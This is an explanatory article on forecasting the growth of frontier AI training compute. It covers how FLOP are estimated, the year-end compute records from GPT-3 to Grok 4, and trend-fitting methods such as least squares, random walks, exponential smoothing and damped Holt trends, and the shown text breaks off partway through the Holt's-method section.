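# How well smoothed trend extrapolation forecasts frontier AI training compute growth

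## What training compute is and how its growth is expressed

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one artificial intelligence model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, keeps a table of notable models. The largest training run of 2010 in that table took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the largest of 2025 took 5.0 × 10²⁶, roughly ten billion times as many. Because this growth has been fast and regular, forecasters often extrapolate it. They estimate a yearly growth rate from past models, smooth it so that no single release moves it too far, and carry it forward. It is less clear than the method's popularity suggests whether this works, or whether it can warn of a change in the growth rate before the change appears in the data.

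People track training compute because it correlates with what models can do. In an article with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI called it the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. Lawmakers use it too. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

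### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a measure of speed. Chips often multiply and add in one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the compute section of its database documentation, counts that as two FLOP, and counts high-precision and low-precision operations equally. Some older papers use the petaflop/s-day instead, which is about 10²⁰ FLOP.

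Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training is everything afterwards, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Epoch AI's main compute figure covers a model's pretraining and that of any earlier model the developer built on, and a separate column gives fine-tuning compute. DataHub, which hosts a copy of Epoch's database, also lists a field for post-training compute. Experiments that a company runs before it decides how to train a model do not count towards any one model, though they can be large. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes companies putting a lot of their total compute into them.

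Developers sometimes publish the FLOP figure. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the two main ways to estimate it when they don't.

One is to count operations from the design of the model. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

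training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training compute includes every pass over the same text. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token, it includes only the computation done by the active part.

For example, the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow, had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The formula gives 6 × (2.13 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula's estimate is higher because about 62 million of the parameters are in embedding tables, where the model looks up values without doing arithmetic on them. The formula is more accurate for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, because embedding tables are a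 tiny share of the total.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because processors wait for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. At a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, an assumed utilisation of 0.3 and 86,400 seconds in a day, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the true utilisation was 0.5, the total would be two-thirds higher. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

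Developers of the biggest recent models often don't publish the details needed to calculate training compute. Epoch AI's compute figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is accompanied by an estimate of 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI warns that both numbers rest largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. Its database gives each record a confidence label based on a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 30. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the inputs came from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

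Epoch AI cross-checked the growth rate by multiplying chip speed, number of chips and training time for the leading models where it had all three. The product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year, compared with 4.2 for the compute figures in the database. This agreement offers some reassurance, but the check is not fully independent because Epoch AI calculates some of those compute figures from the same hardware details.

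### Growth factors, orders of magnitude and doubling times

Training compute has grown so much that earlier models are hard to see on a linear axis. If the bar for Grok 4 were a metre tall, the bar for GPT-4 would be about four centimetres and the bar for GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, would be less than a millimetre. Analysts therefore plot the logarithm of compute. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the running record this way, so each unit on the vertical axis is a tenfold increase.

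Steady exponential growth then becomes a straight line. Suppose compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by a growth factor g every year. After t years it is

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ, and so log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

The slope of the line, log₁₀ g, is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) per year. The log scale also suits the errors in the data, which are multiplicative. An estimate that may be off by a factor of 3 has an error bar of about half a unit in each direction, whether the model is GPT-3 or Grok 4.

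The third common way to state the rate is the doubling time, which in months is 12 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ g, or about 3.6 divided by the OOM a year. Growth of 4 times a year is 0.60 OOM a year and a doubling every 6.0 months; 5 times is 0.70 OOM and 5.2 months; and 6 times is 0.78 OOM and 4.6 months. Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold at 4 times a year, 3,100-fold at 5 and 7,800-fold at 6.

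Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, says that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year for this rate. Other samples give different rates. For example, the headline figure on Epoch AI's page for all notable models is 4.4 times a year since 2010.

A frontier model here is one that was among the largest by training compute when it was released. GPT-3 therefore remains a frontier model in the data, even though many later models used more training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) counts the top 10 models as frontier. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's database page used the top 5, as does the dashboard's trend for language models.

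These figures don't account for better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance, and it improves as researchers find better designs and training recipes. Effective compute multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency since some base year. If later methods need only a third of the compute that the base year's methods needed for the same performance, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. A forecast of effective compute therefore extrapolates both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is much harder to measure.

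### The record since 2020

The simplest series is the record, meaning the largest training run known at each date. The table below shows the record based on Epoch AI's list of notable models, with one entry omitted for reasons explained below the table.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ FLOP | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 | 2.8 |
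| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 23.57 | 1.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | Oct 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 23.93 | 2.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Laboratory | Dec 2021 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.00 | 1.2 |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 24.40 | 2.5 |
| Minerva | Google | Jun 2022 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 24.43 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25.32 | 7.8 |
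| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | Nov 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 25.34 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 25.70 | 2.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 26.54 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 26.70 | 1.4 |

The missing entry is FLAN 137B, a Google model from September 2021 that the list puts at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would make it the record holder until PaLM, but the number looks wrong. For a model with 137 billion parameters, the six-operations formula implies that Google used about 2.4 trillion training tokens, three times as many as it implies for PaLM. The list also puts LaMDA, another large Google language model from five months later, at only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

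The record each December, in log₁₀ FLOP, was 23.49 for 2020, 24.00 for 2021, 24.43 for 2022, 25.70 for 2023, 25.70 for 2024 and 26.70 for 2025. Including FLAN would raise the 2021 value to 24.30 and leave the others unchanged. Revisions to compute estimates can also change the series. An earlier Epoch AI list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP had Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, 0.12 higher on the log scale than the current figure. That revision does not affect the 2025 year-end value because Grok 4 came later the same year.

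The training compute record has risen unevenly. Growth of 5 times a year would add 0.70 orders of magnitude every year, but the actual yearly gains were 0.51, 0.43, 1.27, 0 and 1.00. GPT-4 and Grok 3 each multiplied the record by seven or more, while several other models barely raised it. After Gemini Ultra, more than fourteen months passed without a new record, and Grok 3 then made up for the missed growth in a single step.

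The record for training compute moves in steps, partly because it is a running maximum, which can't fall and rises only when someone finishes a larger run than any before. Growth rates estimated from it therefore depend heavily on the end date. Measured from the end of 2020, the record had grown about 5.4 times a year by the end of 2023, 3.6 times a year by the end of 2024 and 4.4 times a year by the end of 2025. Someone calculating the rate in December 2024 could have reported a sharp slowdown that would have looked like a false alarm two months later. Tracking the top 5 or top 10 models instead of the single largest makes the steps smaller, because more releases feed into the estimate.

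Measured growth also depends on the starting date. The record rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, while Epoch AI's dashboard shows the top-5 trend for language models rising about 10,000-fold since 2020. These are different measures, but much of the gap comes from their starting points. At the start of 2020, the largest language model in the list was Google's T5-11B, at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The rise from T5-11B to Grok 4 is 15,000-fold.

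### Description, projection and forecast

"Training compute grows five times a year" can mean three different things. It can describe models that already exist, in which case it is wrong only if the data or the fit is wrong.

A projection shows what training compute would be if its growth rate stayed the same. Starting from Grok 4's 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, growth of 5 times a year would lead to 2.5 × 10²⁷ in July 2026 and 1.25 × 10²⁸ in July 2027. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at a fifth of the level projected for July 2026, although estimates for 2026 models have gaps. Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute the projection, which was conditional on the rate holding.

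A forecast makes a claim about the future, and a usable one includes a probability, such as a 70% chance that some developer trains a model with more than 10²⁸ FLOP by a given date. The outcome can then count as evidence against the forecast. Published statements often meet this standard only in part. In its 2024 article, Epoch AI recommended 4–5 times a year as a baseline for expected growth, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups, and thought the rate likely to hold in the near future if neither appeared. That forecast is conditional, and Epoch AI did not say how likely the condition is. Its projection of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP goes further, giving median, conservative and aggressive scenarios with 80% intervals around them. Those intervals cover uncertain inputs within each scenario, such as hardware prices and the length of training runs, but not how likely each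 scenario is.

The interval of 4 to 6 times a year around the headline rate shows the uncertainty in the estimate of past growth. It is not a 90% range for next year's growth, which would also have to allow for the gap between any one model and the trend line, and for the chance that the trend itself changes.

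## Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute

The usual way to get a growth factor from a list of models is a log-linear fit, a straight line through the logarithm of training compute plotted against release date. Its equation is

log₁₀ Cᵢ = a + b × tᵢ + eᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the training compute of model i and tᵢ is its release date in years. The residual eᵢ is the vertical distance between the model and the line. Least squares, the standard fitting method, sets a and b to minimize the sum of the squared residuals. The slope b is the growth rate in OOM a year, so compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. To forecast, the analyst puts a future date into the equation and sets the residual to zero.

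For example, a least-squares fit to the year-end records from 2020 to 2025, with time measured in years from the end of 2020, gives a = 23.40 and b = 0.64. At that slope, compute grows by a factor of 4.4 a year. Extending the line to the end of 2026 gives a logarithm of 27.25, or about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Every observation counts equally in the sum of squares, but some have much more influence on the slope. The formula for the slope is

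b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄) × log₁₀ Cᵢ ÷ Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date. An observation's effect on the slope is proportional to its distance from t̄, so models at the two ends of the period have the most leverage. If Grok 4 had actually taken twice the listed compute, the growth factor in the example would be 4.8 instead of 4.4. Doubling the 2023 figure, near the middle, would raise it only to 4.5.

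### Which models to include

The answer depends heavily on the list of models. In its May 2024 article, Epoch AI fitted a single line to each of three overlapping sets:

| Models | Period | Growth factor per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Running top 10 by compute | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |

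Extended for five years, these rates multiply compute by about 1,200, 4,200 and 77,000.

A model can count as notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations or if it set a state-of-the-art result on a recognised benchmark. Many small academic models qualify, so the slope for notable models describes compute growth for a typical well-known model. The running top 10 excludes most small models, so it is more relevant to forecasting the largest training run. Its models also lie closer to their fitted line. When Epoch AI fitted each line to nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, the mean squared error for the top 10 was less than a quarter of that for all notable models.

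The rate for language models, 9.5 times a year, is so high because the series starts when they used little compute. Epoch AI explains that they grew quickly from this low base until about 2020, when the largest of them caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. A forecast at 9.5 times a year would therefore extend catch-up growth that had already ended. Fitting a single line to only the ten largest language models doesn't fix this, since it gives 10.0 times a year. Epoch AI got a lower rate, 5.0 times a year, by letting the slope change in mid-2020.

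Epoch AI has since refitted the line for all notable models, now 428 of them, and found growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The headline figure on the same page is still 4.4, but that discrepancy is small compared with the differences between samples.

A trend fitted to very few models can be very imprecise. Epoch AI found that training compute grew 5.3 times a year for OpenAI's top models. Using only the five flagship GPT models, it estimated 10.9 times a year, with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6.

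### Cut-offs and outliers

The choice of ten frontier models is arbitrary, so Epoch AI repeated the fit for the running top N with every N from 5 to 20. The growth factor stayed between 5.15 and 5.44. In a separate analysis of models since 2018, where the top 10 grew 4.2 times a year, Epoch AI found no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15. Starting in 2017 or 2019 instead of 2018 also made little difference.

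These tests vary only the number in the rule. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a different rule, which classed a model as large-scale if its log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. Epoch AI applied a rule of this kind to its 2024 data and got growth of 3.7 times a year. Over five years, growth of 5.3 times a year would lead to six times as much compute as growth of 3.7. The older threshold also involved some judgement, since Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the unusually large models by eye and then set the number to match.

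The best-known outliers are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind released in 2017. Epoch AI considered them unrepresentative because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Removing them raises the single slope for the top 10 only from 5.26 to 5.30 times a year, because they sit near the middle of the period, where points have little leverage. But if the fit allows the slope to change around 2018, removing them raises growth after the change from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year.

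AlphaGo Zero had more leverage in earlier studies, where it came at the end or beginning of the data. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew nearly 12 times a year. Alex Lyzhov later found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, noting that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero made the first trend steeper and the second flatter. Sevilla and colleagues, who compare the two studies, attribute the disagreement to small samples and to the assumption that all models follow one trend.

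They also advise against fitting lines to record-setting models, because outliers are likely to dominate the fit. In their own results for 2016 to 2022, the line accounted for 66% of the variation in log compute with the two AlphaGo systems included and 93% without them. Removing those systems also increased the number of records from seven to nine, because several later models had used less compute than AlphaGo Zero.

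Those models are no longer outliers in the data. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies about 2 × 10²³, some 300 times as much. The new figure may leave out the simulated games, but Epoch AI doesn't explain the change alongside the table.

### Uncertainty about the slope and about the next model

Epoch AI calculated the intervals in its 2024 article by bootstrapping. It drew models at random from its list, allowing repeats, and refitted the line, repeating this about 1,000 times to see how much the slope varied. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 in each round, because two ways of estimating compute had differed by about that much. Neither procedure accounts for an error that makes all the recent estimates too high or all of them too low.

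A slope fitted to a short period is much less certain. Using only models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8.

A longer list narrows the interval for the slope but not the scatter of individual models around the line. In the fit to 428 models, release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in log compute. For a new observation at date t*, the variance of the forecast error combines the two:

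s² × [1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² ÷ Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²]

where s is the standard deviation of the residuals and n is the number of observations. The 1 stands for the scatter of the new observation itself, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about the slope. That last term grows with distance into the future. More data shrinks everything except the 1.

For the six year-end records, s is 0.27 OOM. The forecast's standard error, the square root of the variance above, is 0.37 OOM one year ahead and 0.57 OOM five years ahead.

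A five-year forecast should probably be more uncertain than that. The formula assumes that a fixed line underlies the data and that the residuals are independent. If one year's record is far above the line, the model still predicts that the next will be on it. But a company that built a cluster large enough for that run still has it a year later, so the next record is likely to be above the line too.

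### Letting the surprises accumulate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead of a line:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year's value builds on the previous year's, so shocks have a permanent effect. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. That average depends only on the first and last values in the window, because the values in between cancel out.

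The forecast error has two sources. The τ shocks still to come add up to a variance of K²τ. The estimate of the drift is also off, with a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by τ². In total,

variance of forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

A longer history reduces the τ²/m term, but even perfect knowledge of the drift would leave the future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on cost data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules and many industrial chemicals. From each past year, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The random walk was more accurate on average than a trend line, especially over short horizons. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could reproduce the larger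 errors by assuming that shocks are positively correlated, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the maximum in the main test.

This is good evidence that trend extrapolation can work and that its errors are predictable, but it is weaker evidence about training compute. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full history, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop, and so would probably have made larger errors.

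They were also forecasting costs, whereas training compute is a quantity, and it grows mostly because companies spend more. Their early work on production volumes suggested that volumes depart from exponential growth more systematically than costs do. They note that a forecast of nuclear power based on production up to 1980 would have been far more optimistic than one made in 2015.

Information about production did not solve the problem for costs either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the time trend with Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production. The two methods' errors were similar in size and, in the vast majority of cases, in the same direction.

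### The formula applied to the compute record

The five yearly gains in the record from 2020 to 2025 average 0.64 OOM, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Putting K = 0.50 and m = 5 into the formula gives a standard error of 0.50 × √1.2 ≈ 0.55 OOM one year ahead and 0.50 × √10 ≈ 1.58 OOM five years ahead. These figures and those in the table below are illustrative calculations from the year-end records, not published forecasts.

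| Forecast for end of | Random walk, log₁₀ FLOP | Standard error | Straight line, log₁₀ FLOP | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27.34 | 0.55 | 27.25 | 0.37 |
| 2027 | 27.98 | 0.84 | 27.89 | 0.41 |
| 2028 | 28.62 | 1.09 | 28.53 | 0.46 |
| 2030 | 29.91 | 1.58 | 29.81 | 0.57 |

The two methods give nearly the same central forecast but very different standard errors. For 2030, one standard error is a factor of 38 in either direction for the random walk and less than 4 for the straight line.

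Five changes are also too few to estimate K precisely. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using the Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With five changes, a 90% range extends 2.13 standard errors each way, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution. For the end of 2026, the range extends a factor of about 15 above and below the central forecast. For 2030, it extends 3.4 OOM each way, more than the 3.2 OOM of growth in the central forecast. The lower end is therefore below Grok 4's training compute, which is impossible because a record can't fall.

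A standard deviation of 0.50 OOM is large, but it may be normal for something growing this fast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were more erratic, and their fitted line implies a standard deviation of 0.50 OOM at the growth rate in the compute record. The match is partly luck, because that rate is well beyond the range of their data. The fastest technology they included, DNA sequencing, improved at little more than half that rate.

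### Why these ranges may be too wide

The compute record moves in steps, so some of the variation in the yearly changes comes from release dates. Epoch AI's list dates Gemini 1.0 Ultra to 6 December 2023. If Google DeepMind had released it four weeks later, the record would have risen by 0.91 OOM in 2023 and 0.36 in 2024, instead of 1.27 and 0. The standard deviation would be 0.29 instead of 0.50, and the standard errors would fall to 0.32 OOM one year ahead and 0.92 five years ahead.

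Steps also tend to cancel out over time, because a big jump makes another one soon afterwards less likely and a flat year leaves room to catch up. The basic formula ignores this because it treats shocks as independent. Farmer and Lafond have a version that adds a share θ of each year's shock to the following year's change, so a negative θ means that part of the shock reverses. With θ = −0.5, the one-year standard error stays at 0.55 OOM, but the five-year error drops from 1.58 to 1.05. With θ = 0.63, the value that matched their technologies, the five-year error rises to 2.0. The record since 2020 looks more like the negative case, but five changes are too few to be sure. Farmer and Lafond considered windows this short too unreliable for estimating θ for a single technology, so they used one value for all of them.

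With errors this large, a year without a new record is only weak evidence that growth has slowed. If Grok 4 still holds the record at the end of 2026, the random-walk forecast will have been 0.64 OOM too high, or about 1.2 standard errors. If the underlying growth rate hasn't changed, the chance of a shortfall at least that large is around 15%. The corresponding chance for the straight line, which has narrower errors, is about 11%.

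## How smoothing weights recent observations

An ordinary least-squares line gives a model from 2010 the same weight as one from last month. If growth has changed since 2010, the older models bias the estimate towards the old rate. Forecasters can reduce this bias by giving recent observations more weight, but the estimate then becomes noisier because it depends mostly on fewer observations.

### Shorter windows

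The simplest way is to discard everything before some date. With yearly data, and yₜ for the logarithm of compute at the end of year t, the growth rate over the last m years is

b = (yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ) ÷ m

With a small m, the estimate follows recent growth closely, while a large m averages out more noise. All years inside the window have equal weight and earlier years have none, so the estimate can fall after a year of rapid growth if an even faster year drops out. With a two-year window, the year-end compute records gave an estimate of 0.64 OOM a year at the end of 2024. A year later the estimate was 0.50, even though the record had just risen tenfold, because the larger gain of 2023 had dropped out of the window.

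Short windows are also imprecise. If yearly changes vary independently with a standard deviation of K, the standard error of b over an m-year window is K ÷ √m. Using the K of 0.50 OOM found for the compute record, the standard error is 0.22 OOM for a five-year window and 0.35 OOM for a two-year window.

Using a long history can make forecasts less accurate if the series has occasional large shocks. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, simulated yearly economic series in which such a shock occurred about one year in a hundred. With 250 years of data, forecasts that used only the last 40 had an average error of 14%, compared with 23% for forecasts that used everything. This doesn't justify a window of two or three years, since Farmer and Lafond got better forecasts from longer histories.

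### Simple exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing lets old observations fade instead of cutting them off. Robert Brown developed it for the US Navy during the Second World War as part of a system for aiming depth charges at submarines, according to Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, a review of the field. The simplest version tracks a level L:

Lₜ = α × yₜ + (1 − α) × Lₜ₋₁

The smoothing parameter α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the level equals the newest observation, and at α = 0 it never changes. The formula can also be written as Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + α × (yₜ − Lₜ₋₁), so the level moves by a fraction α of the difference between the newest observation and the previous level.

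Substituting the formula into itself gives the weight on each past observation. The newest gets α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. The time for a weight to halve is log 0.5 ÷ log(1 − α):

| Smoothing parameter | Weights on the three newest observations | Periods for a weight to halve | Equally weighted observations with the same noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20, 0.16, 0.13 | 3.1 | 9 |
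| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The last column is (2 − α) ÷ α, which assumes a long series with independent noise. A period is the interval between observations, so with a parameter of 0.2, the weight on older data shrinks four times as fast with quarterly observations as with yearly ones.

Simple smoothing forecasts the same level for every future date, so it forecasts growing quantities poorly. If log compute rises by a steady b each year, the forecast for next year ends up too low by b ÷ α. At 0.7 OOM a year and α = 0.2, the shortfall is 3.5 OOM, or a factor of about 3,000.

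It makes more sense to smooth the yearly changes and use the result as the growth rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.64 OOM a year, or 4.4 times, and the yearly changes scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.50 OOM. One standard error either side of the true rate then spans 3.0 to 6.4 times a year with a smoothing parameter of 0.2, and 1.7 to 11 times with 0.8. But with 0.2 the estimate takes about three years to reflect half of a lasting change in growth, while with 0.8 it reflects four-fifths of the change in the first year.

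Castle and colleagues faced the same trade-off in their entry to a forecasting competition. Shifting the next forecast by the entire last error fully corrects for a sudden, lasting change in level, but only adds noise if nothing has changed. For yearly data, they shifted the forecast by half the last error, after capping that error at two standard errors. The gain over making no correction was small but consistent.

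### Holt's method

Charles Holt worked on the same problem in the 1950s, independently of Brown, and smoothed the level and the growth rate together:

Lₜ = α × yₜ + (1 − α) × (Lₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = γ × (Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ) × bₜ₋₁

forecast for τ years ahead = Lₜ + τ × bₜ

The first line mixes the new observation with its forecast. The second mixes the latest change in the level with the previous growth rate, bₜ₋₁. A high α starts the next forecast close to the newest observation, and a high γ, the trend parameter, keeps the growth rate close to the latest change in the level. If the new observation differs from its forecast by e, the new level differs from that forecast by αe and the growth rate changes by αγe.

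Applied to log compute, Holt's method forecasts a straight line, like the fitted lines in the previous section. It differs only in how it weights past observations to set the line's starting height and slope. With γ = 0 the slope estimate never changes, and with α = 1 the line starts exactly at the latest observation. If both hold, Holt's method becomes a random walk with a fixed drift.

### Damped trends

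Holt's method extends the current growth rate indefinitely. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping factor φ that shrinks the growth rate at each step:

Lₜ = α × yₜ + (1 − α) × (Lₜ₋₁ + φ × bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = γ × (Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ) × φ × bₜ₋₁

forecast for τ years ahead = Lₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^τ) × bₜ

At φ = 1 this is Holt's method, and at φ = 0 it is simple smoothing. For values in between, the forecast flattens out toward Lₜ + bₜ × φ ÷ (1 − φ). The textbook section *7.2 Trend methods* usually restricts φ to between 0.8 and 0.98, and treats 0.9 as fairly strong damping.

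Suppose compute is growing by 0.7 OOM, or about fivefold, a year. The table compares a forecast in which that rate continues for five more years with a damped forecast at φ = 0.9.

| Years ahead | Damped growth that year (OOM) | As a growth factor | Total growth, damped (OOM) | Total growth, undamped (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
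| 4 | 0.46 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Over five years, the undamped forecast multiplies compute by about 3,200 and the damped one by about 380. The first year's forecasts are hardly distinguishable, so a year of data could not show which was right. Five-year growth also depends heavily on φ, rising from 1.9 OOM at φ = 0.8 to 3.3 OOM at φ = 0.98. Some software starts damping only in the second year, and Gardner sees no statistical reason for that. Here, that delay would raise the five-year total at φ = 0.9 from 2.6 to 2.9 OOM, almost doubling the compute forecast.

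In a damped forecast, growth slows without a stated cause. The ceiling in this example is 6.3 orders of magnitude above today's level, but it follows from the damping parameter φ and does not account for chips, money or electricity.

### Weights that decay with calendar age

The formulas so far assume evenly spaced observations, whereas companies release models whenever they finish them. Discounted least squares handles irregular dates directly. It fits the usual line, but multiplies each squared residual by a weight that depends on the model's age. The analyst chooses a and b to minimize

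Σ β^(T − tᵢ) × (log₁₀ Cᵢ − a − b × tᵢ)²

where T is the date of the forecast and β is the share of its weight that an observation keeps after each year. At β = 1 this is ordinary least squares. At β = 0.8 a weight halves in 3.1 years, and at β = 0.2 in about five months.

Discounted fitting is closely related to exponential smoothing. Gardner explains that, in a long, evenly spaced series, simple smoothing is equivalent to a discounted fit of a constant with β = 1 − α. A discounted straight-line fit is equivalent to a version of Holt's method with only one free parameter. For β = 0.8, each forecast error shifts the level by 36% of the error and the growth rate by 4%. Gardner also describes Wright's procedure, which adapts simple smoothing and Holt's method to gaps and irregular intervals by weighting each observation according to its age.

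The next table applies discounted least squares to the eleven record-setting models from GPT-3 to Grok 4, using their release months. The calculations illustrate how the weighting behaves, but record-setters are a poor sample for measuring a trend.

| Data up to | Growth factor, equal weights | Growth factor, β = 0.8 | Growth factor, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
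| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

With β = 0.2, GPT-4 had more than half of the total weight on the day of its release, and the estimate of training compute growth jumped to ten times a year. Nine months later, the estimate had halved. The estimates with β = 0.8 barely changed.

A fit to record-setters alone also can't register a stall. During a gap between records, like the one after Gemini Ultra, every weight shrinks by the same proportion, so the fitted slope doesn't change, however small β is. A year-end series does show the stall, because a flat year appears in it as zero growth. A fit to the top 10 models can show it too, as long as large models that don't break the record keep entering the list.

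### Holt's method on the compute record

An initial literature search found no published study that applies exponential smoothing to training compute, although one may exist. The year-end records from 2020 to 2025 are enough to try Holt's method but too few to judge how well it forecasts.

In this example α is 1, so the level is always the latest record. That is a natural choice because the record can't fall. The growth rate starts at 0.84 OOM a year, or 6.9 times, which is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier models from data before June 2020. With α = 1, the update simplifies to

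new growth rate = old growth rate + γ × forecast error

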